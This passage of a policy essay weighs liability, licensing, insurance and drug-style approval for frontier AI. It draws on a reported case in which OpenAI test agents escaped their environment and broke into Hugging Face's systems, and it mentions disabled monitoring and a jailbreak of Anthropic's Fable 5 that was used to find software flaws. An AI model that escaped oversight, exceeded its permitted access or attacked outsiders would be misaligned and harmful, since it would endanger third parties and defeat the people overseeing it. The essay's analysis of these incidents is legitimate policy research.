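The ranges are wide where only the month is known. In the Australian case, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the access. A law requiring a company to report incidents within three days of discovery could not have removed that part of the delay, but better monitoring might have.

The ten-day figure for Hugging Face also makes OpenAI look better than it should, because Hugging Face had made its own announcement after five days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

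Many other incidents are still private. California alleges that when it sued in November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80. These figures cover all losses of control, not just attacks on outsiders.

### What a licence at release would have missed

All the incidents in the table happened during training or testing, so a licence required only at release would not have covered them. In the Hugging Face case the regulator might never have examined the model that did most of the damage, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

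A release licence could have increased the risk. OpenAI says it runs tests such as ExploitGym before releasing a model so that it can design suitable safeguards, and a licensing authority would probably demand the same evidence. Companies would then run more such tests, with the safeguards off and a deadline approaching. The law would therefore have to regulate the safety of the tests as well as their results.

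Before any of these incidents, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warned in *Catastrophic Liability* that a company might use its most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up its research, with less and less human oversight and without regulators knowing. *Certified Safe* also lists secret internal use among its five major challenges, and recommends regulating models from early development until after release.

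A licence to train could have required safeguards that OpenAI lacked, such as an automatic halt after any escape and an outsider's approval before a restart. The approval rule would have applied to the restart on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the internet again. These rules look obvious now, but a regulator might not have written them in 2025. Its inspectors would have had no launch to worry about, but it is unclear whether they would have judged the 27 June alert better than OpenAI's staff did.

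A rule that covered only dangerous experiments would have missed the spreadsheet task in May. Officials would also have to cover ordinary training runs, which means monitoring the company's computers all the time instead of reviewing a short list of hazardous tests.

### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. But when it reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, it knew only that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

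*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents had used some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realized only then that its investigation and Hugging Face's concerned the same event.

California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, which the state considers proof of poor monitoring. OpenAI says it had detected suspicious activity the day before. Either way, the last step in tracing the attack depended on records that only OpenAI had, and on its willingness to share what it found. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on his own computers, no developer would have had records of the attack, and Hugging Face might still not know which model he had used.

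This kind of tracing is easier when the victim, or the person who hurt the victim, used a well-known chatbot. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have begun to hear the first large group of tort cases about general-purpose models, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. Many of these claims concern suicides that the plaintiffs blame on chatbots. In such cases the family knows which product the person used, and the conversations may still exist. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). There, the shooter's account provides the link to OpenAI. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the chatbot, or the failure to report, caused the harm.

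The patient in the pathogen example has neither advantage. She never used the model, and she does not know who made her ill.

### Who sued

By 21 July, Hugging Face knew exactly who had attacked it, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The two companies cooperated on the response. Three other groups went to court instead.

The first was Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, which sued OpenAI on 29 September, 80 days after the break-in began. The harm it claims is indirect. It says it had to divert staff and money from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* describes this diversion as the group's basis for suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents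 from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit".

On 12 November several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits describe the recent escapes, but that much of their case relies on what the companies' leaders have said about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports their claim that the developers know of no reliable way to control their systems.

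California sued OpenAI four days later, 128 days after the break-in began. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state can sue without having been hacked itself, so it avoids the difficulty the nonprofits face.

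California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, take the profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the court might count many more violations, and the order or the loss of profits could cost far more. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

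These cases therefore make it more likely that somebody will sue after a serious incident, but they do little to strengthen the incentive in Shavell's model, where a developer is careful because it expects to pay for the harm it does. The plaintiffs mostly want judges to order future precautions, much as a regulator would. Hugging Face, which suffered the harm in July, has not asked a court for damages.

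### Whether the threat of lawsuits stops companies from looking

Because test results can become evidence against a developer, Ramakrishnan calls relying on liability alone "in certain respects perverse". Such a system could discourage testing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has a flaw that would do $100 million of harm. If it doesn't test, victims would have a 20 percent chance of winning in court, so it expects to pay $2 million. If it tests, it can find the flaw and add safeguards that halve the harm, but the test report would raise the victims' chance of winning to 90 percent, so it expects to pay $4.5 million. Testing would prevent $5 million of harm on average but more than double what the developer expects to pay, even before the cost of the test.

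The developer would prefer to test only if victims had more than a 45 percent chance of winning without the report. Replies to Ramakrishnan amount to ways of raising that chance or getting the information without relying on the company's incentives.

Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge a company by what was reasonable, not by what its competitors did. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat unsafe because it lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly blame a developer for skipping a cheap test that nobody else ran. However, it was clear that a radio would have given the tug's crew weather reports, while the victims of an AI model would have to show what the missing test would have found.

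Kierans and colleagues also argue that careful documentation protects a company, citing research on the nuclear industry. That research, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, found that thorough records of good governance can considerably reduce an operator's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. This gives a careful company a good reason to keep records, but it helps less when a company has found a danger it cannot fix and wants to release the model anyway.

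Ramakrishnan's proposed extra damages for hiding an incident would make concealment more expensive, but they apply only if a victim wins a lawsuit. California's approach does not depend on a victim winning, because it treats misleading assurances about safety as violations in themselves. However, like the state laws that require developers to publish safety plans, it gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep safety statements vague.

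A reporting duty gives the government information even if nobody sues, but it covers only the events in its definition. KQED reported that the Hugging Face attack was not covered by California's AI law. A definition based on deaths or billion-dollar losses will leave out a break-in that injured nobody, even if that break-in is the best warning available.

Investigators can also demand documents. The figure of more than 80 incidents reached the public only because OpenAI gave it to California's attorney general, who had served a subpoena in October. But the state complains that OpenAI supplied mostly public information and blog posts, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit may produce more, since each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other, but OpenAI may fight those demands for months. A private victim cannot demand documents until she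 has identified the company and sued it.

OpenAI's conduct after the attack is mixed evidence on Ramakrishnan's argument. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in its first announcement, before the Iowa Attorney General and 14 others demanded more transparency on 3 August and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. The report came out on 26 August, and fear of lawsuits did not keep out embarrassing details such as the decision not to stop the test on 27 June. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have been sure of keeping it secret. The other incidents are a better test, and among them California counts far more private cases than public ones.

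California is suing OpenAI and using the company's published findings about disabled monitoring as evidence against it. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. Other companies may decide that it is safer to publish less.

Licensing can also give developers a reason not to search very hard for dangers, because an applicant that finds one may lose its licence. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while complying with formal procedures. *Certified Safe* would let the agency add secret tests, which could reduce this temptation.

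Outside investigators are useful only if they can choose what to examine. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins ten days after staff let the June test continue and six weeks after agents first reached the internet.

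## Whether developers could pay, and whether the harm could be undone

A victim who identifies the model that hurt her, sues and wins still has to collect the money. Frontier developers can now pay for much larger accidents than they could a few years ago. But the disasters that supporters of licensing fear would cost many times what any developer has, and money could not repair some of the damage.

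### What victims could collect

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because the company had to publish them before it sold shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the end of June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus. The company then issued about 956 million shares at $83 each and raised $26 billion more from other technology companies, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). These add up to about $237 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since June.

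At $10 million per death, that would pay for about 23,700 deaths. The table compares it with harms of different sizes.

| Harm | Cost | Compared with Anthropic's $237 billion |
|---|---|---|
| What Hugging Face wants from OpenAI after the July attack, in computing power | $100 million | 0.04 percent |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors over copyright | $1.5 billion | 0.6 percent |
| 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | 4 times as much |
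| The illustrative disaster in the trillion-dollar example | $10 trillion | 42 times as much |
| A pandemic that kills ten million people | $100 trillion | 420 times as much |

A developer's money would cover more deaths in court, because American juries usually award less than $10 million for a death. But the developer would then pay for only part of the harm.

Future revenue would not cover the shortfall. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if it paid out all of its revenue at that rate, it would need almost 150 years to cover the $10 trillion disaster.

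OpenAI does not publish its accounts. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had told investors its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI and could pay more than OpenAI or Anthropic, although a parent company usually isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts.

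Insurance adds very little to what developers could pay. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which would pay for 30 deaths at $10 million each. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that both companies were considering using their investors' money to pay for lawsuits. Some companies set aside money for claims in a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its owner, but this adds no money for victims unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers.

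Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI accident may exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

### Why a valuation is not a fund for victims

At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it had promised but not yet issued, far more than $237 billion. But that value depends on the profits investors expect, and an accident can destroy those profits just when victims need the money.

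Suppose a model from a company worth $1.3 trillion does $900 billion of damage. Customers leave, governments suspend the company's other models, and the business loses 60 percent of its value. Even if the victims took over and sold the whole company, they would get $520 billion, or about 58 cents for each dollar of harm.

The company might try to raise money by selling more shares. But investors would be buying a business worth $520 billion that owes $900 billion, so their money would go straight to the victims.

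Valuations also move without any accident. The Paypers reports that investors thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion in early October, but by mid-November some put it at $1.1 trillion. On the first day of trading the share price fell from a high of $115 to about $97, a loss of more than $300 billion in value if the promised shares are included. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the largest share offerings, in which more than half the companies lost at least 50 percent of their value at some point in their first year.

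If Anthropic went bankrupt, victims would also have to share what was left with its suppliers. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If it had $237 billion left, and owed $500 billion to victims and $450 billion to suppliers, the victims would get about $125 billion instead of the full $237 billion. Suppliers would probably claim less than $450 billion, because they could rent the computers to somebody else. But lenders might be paid before the victims if the company had pledged its property to them as collateral, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he would like to borrow eventually, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

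Owners still lose money when the share price falls, even if nobody sues, so they have a reason to prevent accidents that the public would blame on the company. The company in the example would lose $780 billion in market value. However, investors respond to lost profits rather than to the number of victims, so the fall might be much the same whether an accident killed ten thousand people or ten million. Small accidents may not matter much to investors. Anthropic, for example, completed the largest share offering in history less than four months after disclosing that its models had broken into three organizations.

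### What a company does when it cannot pay

A developer that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three sets of precautions. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures, assuming strict liability and that victims always win their cases.

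| Precautions | Price | Chance of disaster | Price plus expected harm | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive precautions are by far the best for society, but the developer does best with the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives it a strong incentive to take better precautions, since a careful company owes nothing. His figures only partly support this. If a court would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable care, the developer would choose them, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive ones, the developer would choose to be negligent and pay $60 million rather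 than $200 million. The comprehensive precautions would be cheaper for the developer only if it had at least $30 billion in assets.

Anthropic could pay for a $200 billion disaster, so for a company of its size the problem begins with larger accidents.

A developer that has already caused a disaster it cannot pay for may gamble for resurrection. The company in the earlier example risked a dangerous launch because it owed victims $300 billion. Without that debt, the launch would have cut the company's expected value from $100 billion to $40 billion, and its owners would have refused.

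Ramakrishnan points out that a developer could reach this position without causing an accident. It might run short of money and decide that its best chance was to build more powerful models faster. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to owe SpaceX's AI division about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, under agreements that run into 2029. That is more than half of its monthly revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic has enough cash to last a long time, and its revenue is growing quickly. A smaller developer with similar commitments might run out of money within a few months if the government suspended its main model.

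### Requiring money in advance

A government could require every developer to set aside a minimum amount of money for compensating victims, for example in government bonds held by a trustee. The fund would keep its value even if the company's shares collapsed. The requirement would also stop a developer from moving dangerous tests into a subsidiary that has no assets to pay victims with.

Requiring developers to set aside money for damages would be expensive. If a company could earn 10 percent a year by investing in its business and 4 percent on bonds, holding $50 billion in bonds would cost it $3 billion a year. At $10 million per death, that fund would cover 5,000 deaths. Requiring enough to cover a pandemic would close every frontier developer, and new companies could meet only a requirement too small to do much about the worst disasters.

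Another remedy is to make officers and directors personally liable, which Ramakrishnan suggests for some catastrophes. At the offering price, Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders owned shares worth nearly $150 billion, so they would already lose a great deal if the company failed. Personal liability would matter most to managers who own few shares. It would not deter managers from gambling for resurrection if a first disaster had already ruined them, because they would have nothing left to lose. Insurers are starting to exclude AI from the policies that protect directors, which strengthens the threat of personal liability but might lead careful people to refuse the job.

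The third cure, compulsory insurance, has the advantage of making the developer pay while it still has money. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion claim means a premium of at least $10 million, even for a company that believes nothing will go wrong. Shavell's condition still applies, because insurance makes a developer more careful only if the insurer can judge its precautions.

Shipping provides evidence of how powerful an insurance requirement can be. Most large oil terminals will not let a tanker dock unless it is insured against spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by CSIS, a Washington policy research organization. Those governments meant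 to stop the oil, but an insurance requirement could stop AI development by accident if no insurer would sell the policy.

### Insurers are trying to avoid AI

Most American companies' ordinary liability policies do not mention AI, so they probably cover harm it causes. But the Insurance Services Office, which writes model policies for the industry, drafted a standard exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. CSIS reports that by April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

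Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a patient wrongly alleged that her hospital had used AI in her treatment, the insurer could refuse to pay the hospital's costs. Other insurers have asked for an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own.

Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about a single large claim. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million. If their accidents are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than twice that. But if all 1,000 use the same AI model, one flaw might cause all of them to have accidents at once. The average cost is still $100 million, but the insurer now needs $10 billion in reserve.

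Insurers also know too little to price the risk. A chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while copyright claims cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. In a June 2026 analysis, the insurance broker Gallagher Re found that insurers could not evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to the most powerful ones and those models already score nearly full marks on public tests.

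Some insurers do sell policies for AI. Munich Re pays customers if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Two newer companies also offer cover, Armilla up to $25 million and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. These amounts suit a bank that uses a chatbot but are too small for the company that built the underlying model.

Developers use contracts to pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though it offers more protection for claims about copyright or similar rights. Outside those exceptions, a hospital that paid $200,000 a year and lost $20 million because of a faulty model could recover only $200,000. The contract does not bind an injured patient, who never signed it, but if the patient sued the hospital and won, the hospital would bear nearly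 all the cost.

### The nuclear precedent

Insurers have refused to cover a new technology before. In the 1950s they would not insure commercial nuclear power at a price that electric utilities could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, and the current version runs to 2065.

The Act covers accidents in two layers. The owner of each reactor buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. Once that money runs out, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress has to decide whether taxpayers should pay. The second layer gives every owner a reason to care how safely its competitors operate.

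Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would adapt this system to frontier AI. His plan covers "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have caused one. The developer's liability would have three features:

- *Strict:* it would pay even if it had been careful.
- *Exclusive:* victims could not sue anyone else, such as the hospital using the model. Insurers would then know whose risk they were covering, and there would be fewer lawsuits.
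- *Limited:* it would owe nothing above a fixed amount, because no insurer can price an unlimited risk.

The developer would have to insure itself up to the limit. Trout hopes insurers would then act almost as regulators, and nuclear power gives him some grounds for this. American Nuclear Insurers, a single pool of insurers, covers harm to the public and sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. A separate insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

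The difficulty is where to set the limit. Trout says it should be well above what developers could pay by themselves, since a lower limit would reduce what they stand to lose. In 2024 he suggested that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers do less work but not take more care. Anthropic alone now has more than that in cash, so a $200 billion limit would protect it from part of the liability it faces today. In the trillion-dollar example, liability alone left the disaster 20 times as likely as it should be, and with a $200 billion limit it would be 50 times as likely, even if victims always won. The insurers' inspections would have to make up the difference.

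Nobody offers a $200 billion policy, which would be more than 600 times OpenAI's reported cover. If the insurers had to keep $200 billion ready, and their investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for risking it, the cover would cost $10 billion a year before counting expected claims. That is about 15 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Several developers could share the cost of one pool, but a flaw shared by their models might use up the money for all of them.

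CSIS doubts that the nuclear system would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, one federal agency oversees them, and an accident happens at one plant. A flawed AI model could do damage in thousands of businesses at once, and officials might struggle to decide whether this was one accident or many. The comparison is closer for an AI model that helps start a pandemic, since that would be a single disaster involving one model, if anyone could trace it.

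Trout and CSIS expect the government to cover losses too large for private insurers. Victims would be more likely to receive some compensation, but taxpayers would bear part of the risk that developers profit from. Charging developers a fee that rose with the danger of each model could correct this, but an official would have to set the fee.

### What cyber insurance did not do

Insurance has made some activities safer. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most states and cities have adopted codes written by it and similar bodies. Car insurers pay for crash tests that have influenced car design for decades. But fires and collisions happen every day, so insurers could learn what prevents them.

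Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging precedent. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. They also routinely paid customers' ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals. According to CSIS, their main advice for AI is that governments should require companies to report incidents in a standard form rather than wait for insurers to collect the data.

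CSIS accepts this history but thinks governments can avoid repeating it by licensing independent organizations to check companies' precautions. Insurers could then charge less to developers with good reports. The FRONTIER Act would create such organizations for other reasons.

Trout argues instead that insurers of catastrophic AI risk would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would have no competitors to undercut. A developer that disliked the pool's safety demands could not go elsewhere, because the law would require the insurance. He would regulate the pool's prices or let developers set up their own mutual insurer. The argument explains why nuclear insurers behaved differently from cyber insurers, but nuclear insurers also had engineers who knew how reactors fail. A pool that could not judge a frontier model would have power over developers but would know little about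 which safety measures to demand.

### Harm that money cannot undo

Some very large losses can be repaired. A power grid failure might cost $1 trillion and still be repaired within a year, but deaths are permanent even if insurance pays every claim in full.

Learning about a danger beforehand is more valuable when the loss would be permanent, because people can't try something and then correct the mistake. They may do better to find out more first, even when the expected benefits of going ahead are greater than the expected harm.

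Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring society $100 billion of benefits, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous and publishing it would cause $5 trillion of harm that nobody could stop. The expected harm is $50 billion, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favors publishing now, with an expected net benefit of $50 billion. Now suppose the developer could first spend a year studying the model, which would reduce the benefits by 10 percent.

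| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | $50 billion |
| Wait, and the study always finds a danger | $89 billion |
| Wait, and the study finds half of all dangers | $65 billion |
| Wait, and the study finds nothing | $40 billion |

Waiting is better as long as the study done during the pause would catch a dangerous model at least about 20 percent of the time. It is worse if nobody learns anything, because the risk is the same a year later and the benefits have shrunk.

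The result also changes if the harm can be stopped. If the developer kept the weights and could withdraw a dangerous model in time to prevent 95 percent of the damage, immediate release would be worth about $97 billion, more than waiting. Immediate release would also teach the developer things that no laboratory test could. A limited release, such as Anthropic's decision to give a powerful model first to selected organizations, can provide some of this knowledge at less risk.

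### When delay also kills

The strongest objection to waiting is that delay can also do permanent harm. Suppose a model would make a treatment available a year sooner, and that the treatment saves 100,000 lives a year. If a regulator holds the model back for a year, 100,000 people die whom the treatment would have saved. On a simple count of lives, that certain loss is as bad as a 1 percent chance of killing ten million.

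Few people can say how likely a model is to start a pandemic or how much sooner it would produce a cure. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that it would save the full year, the expected death toll from delay would be 10,000. Medical researchers could also use the model under supervision before any general release, which may provide some of the benefit.

Human extinction changes the comparison again because it would end the benefits as well as human life, whereas a delayed cure still helps everyone who falls ill after it arrives. People who care about future generations therefore accept much longer delays to avoid extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, many of whom are already ill, may reasonably accept less delay.

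Waiting also costs a company more if its competitors don't wait. Suppose the developer in the example would earn $20 billion and could lose $1 trillion in court, with an even chance of not being sued. After expected damages, publishing now is worth $15 billion to it and waiting a year for a reliable study is worth $17.8 billion, so liability alone would be enough to make it wait. But if a competitor took half its customers during that year, waiting would be worth only $8.9 billion, and the developer would publish immediately.

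According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A law that made every developer wait would remove the fear of slowing down alone, but only within the country that passed it. Liability could remove that fear only if each company believed its competitors were equally afraid of being sued, and a competitor close to bankruptcy would not be.

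## Whether regulators and courts can do the job

Licensing requires officials to decide when each developer may release a model. They can err by approving a harmful model or delaying a useful one. Drug regulators have made both mistakes for decades, and economists have tried to measure the resulting harm.

### What drug approval has cost and saved

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. *Certified Safe* explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then had only 60 days to reject a drug and could not demand proof that it worked. Frances Kelsey, the official handling the application, kept asking for more safety evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, but only 17 in the United States. In 1962 Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and required companies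 to prove that new drugs were effective.

The 1962 law also made drugs slower and more expensive to develop. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. According to Congress's audit office, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that dangerous drugs took away no more than 56,000 years, assuming that faster approval was responsible for every drug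 later withdrawn for safety reasons and that those drugs had helped nobody.

The FDA's review deadlines may have done some harm, though. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28, and FDA officials disputed the data. If the pattern is real, an AI licensing authority should speed up its reviews by hiring more examiners rather than through fixed deadlines.

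How strict an approval test should be depends on what happens to people who have to wait. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass. The economist Andrew Lo and two colleagues calculated that for advanced pancreatic cancer the best figure would be above 20 percent, because dying patients lose little by trying a useless drug and a lot by missing a good one. That reasoning works because both mistakes harm the same patients. But if a regulator approves a dangerous AI model, most of the victims may be people who never used it.

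### How far the drug model fits AI

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, considered this question with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying this system would work badly for frontier AI, for four reasons.

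A frontier model is hard to define as a product because it keeps changing. A pill contains the same molecule ten years after approval. Ball points out that AI developers, by contrast, change their models' weights almost weekly, sometimes just to fix a fault. Requiring a new approval for every change would stop these repairs, but requiring none would soon leave the regulator supervising a model it had never tested. Ball proposes supervising the company and all its models instead.

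**Nobody can calculate the probability of the worst harms from AI.** If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies of it, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it kills fewer than about one patient in 1,000. An AI regulator has no similar sample of attempts to cause a pandemic.

A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, and the injuries stop when they stop taking it. But malicious software written with an AI model can spread from one computer to another, and withdrawing the model will not remove it.

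**Many companies may work on the same AI model.** The FDA knows whom to question about a drug because the company that makes it controls it closely. An AI developer has much less control over its model when others retrain and sell it.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. They think governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better tests. Their first reason is the easiest to deal with, because a regulator could license the developer and require new tests only after large changes. The second is the most serious, and Congress cannot remove it by changing the licensing law.

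### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the government before releasing a generative AI service to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most chatbots.

The company first tests its own model under the rules in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, translated by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse, so a model that refuses everything fails.

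The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office then reviews them. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that the authorities also test the model over several rounds. An app that merely calls a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration, and must display the model's name and filing number.

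Scholars disagree about whether China's AI registration process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor quoted by ChinaTalk, writes that lawyers regard the process as companies registering their assessments rather than obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks officials began to treat registration "more like a licensing regime". Sheehan's description fits better if a company cannot launch until officials accept its results, even if the law doesn't call this licensing.

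The system handles many applications. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025 (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025), 748 by the end of that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026, an official notice of completed filings). Officials accepted 133 of them in September and October 2026, more than two a day. Another 955 apps had completed the simpler registration.

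The notice does not say how many services officials refused or how long they took to review the rest. The website Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for a filing and two to three for a registration, but its figures are not official. Foreign companies can wait much longer. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, reached American customers in October 2024 but got Chinese approval only in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Apple also had to find Chinese partners, so the review probably accounts for only part of those 21 months.

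China's experience shows that officials can examine AI services in large numbers. But most of China's tests concern what a chatbot says, and a person can judge an answer about politics by reading it. Testing whether a model can help someone with pathogens is much harder. China's rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not have covered the escape from OpenAI's test environment.

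### Eighteen days in June

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in June 2026 its government took two models off the market within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could use one.

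On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either of two models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can make a new export rule by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, which takes months, or it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. American export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everybody.

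The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

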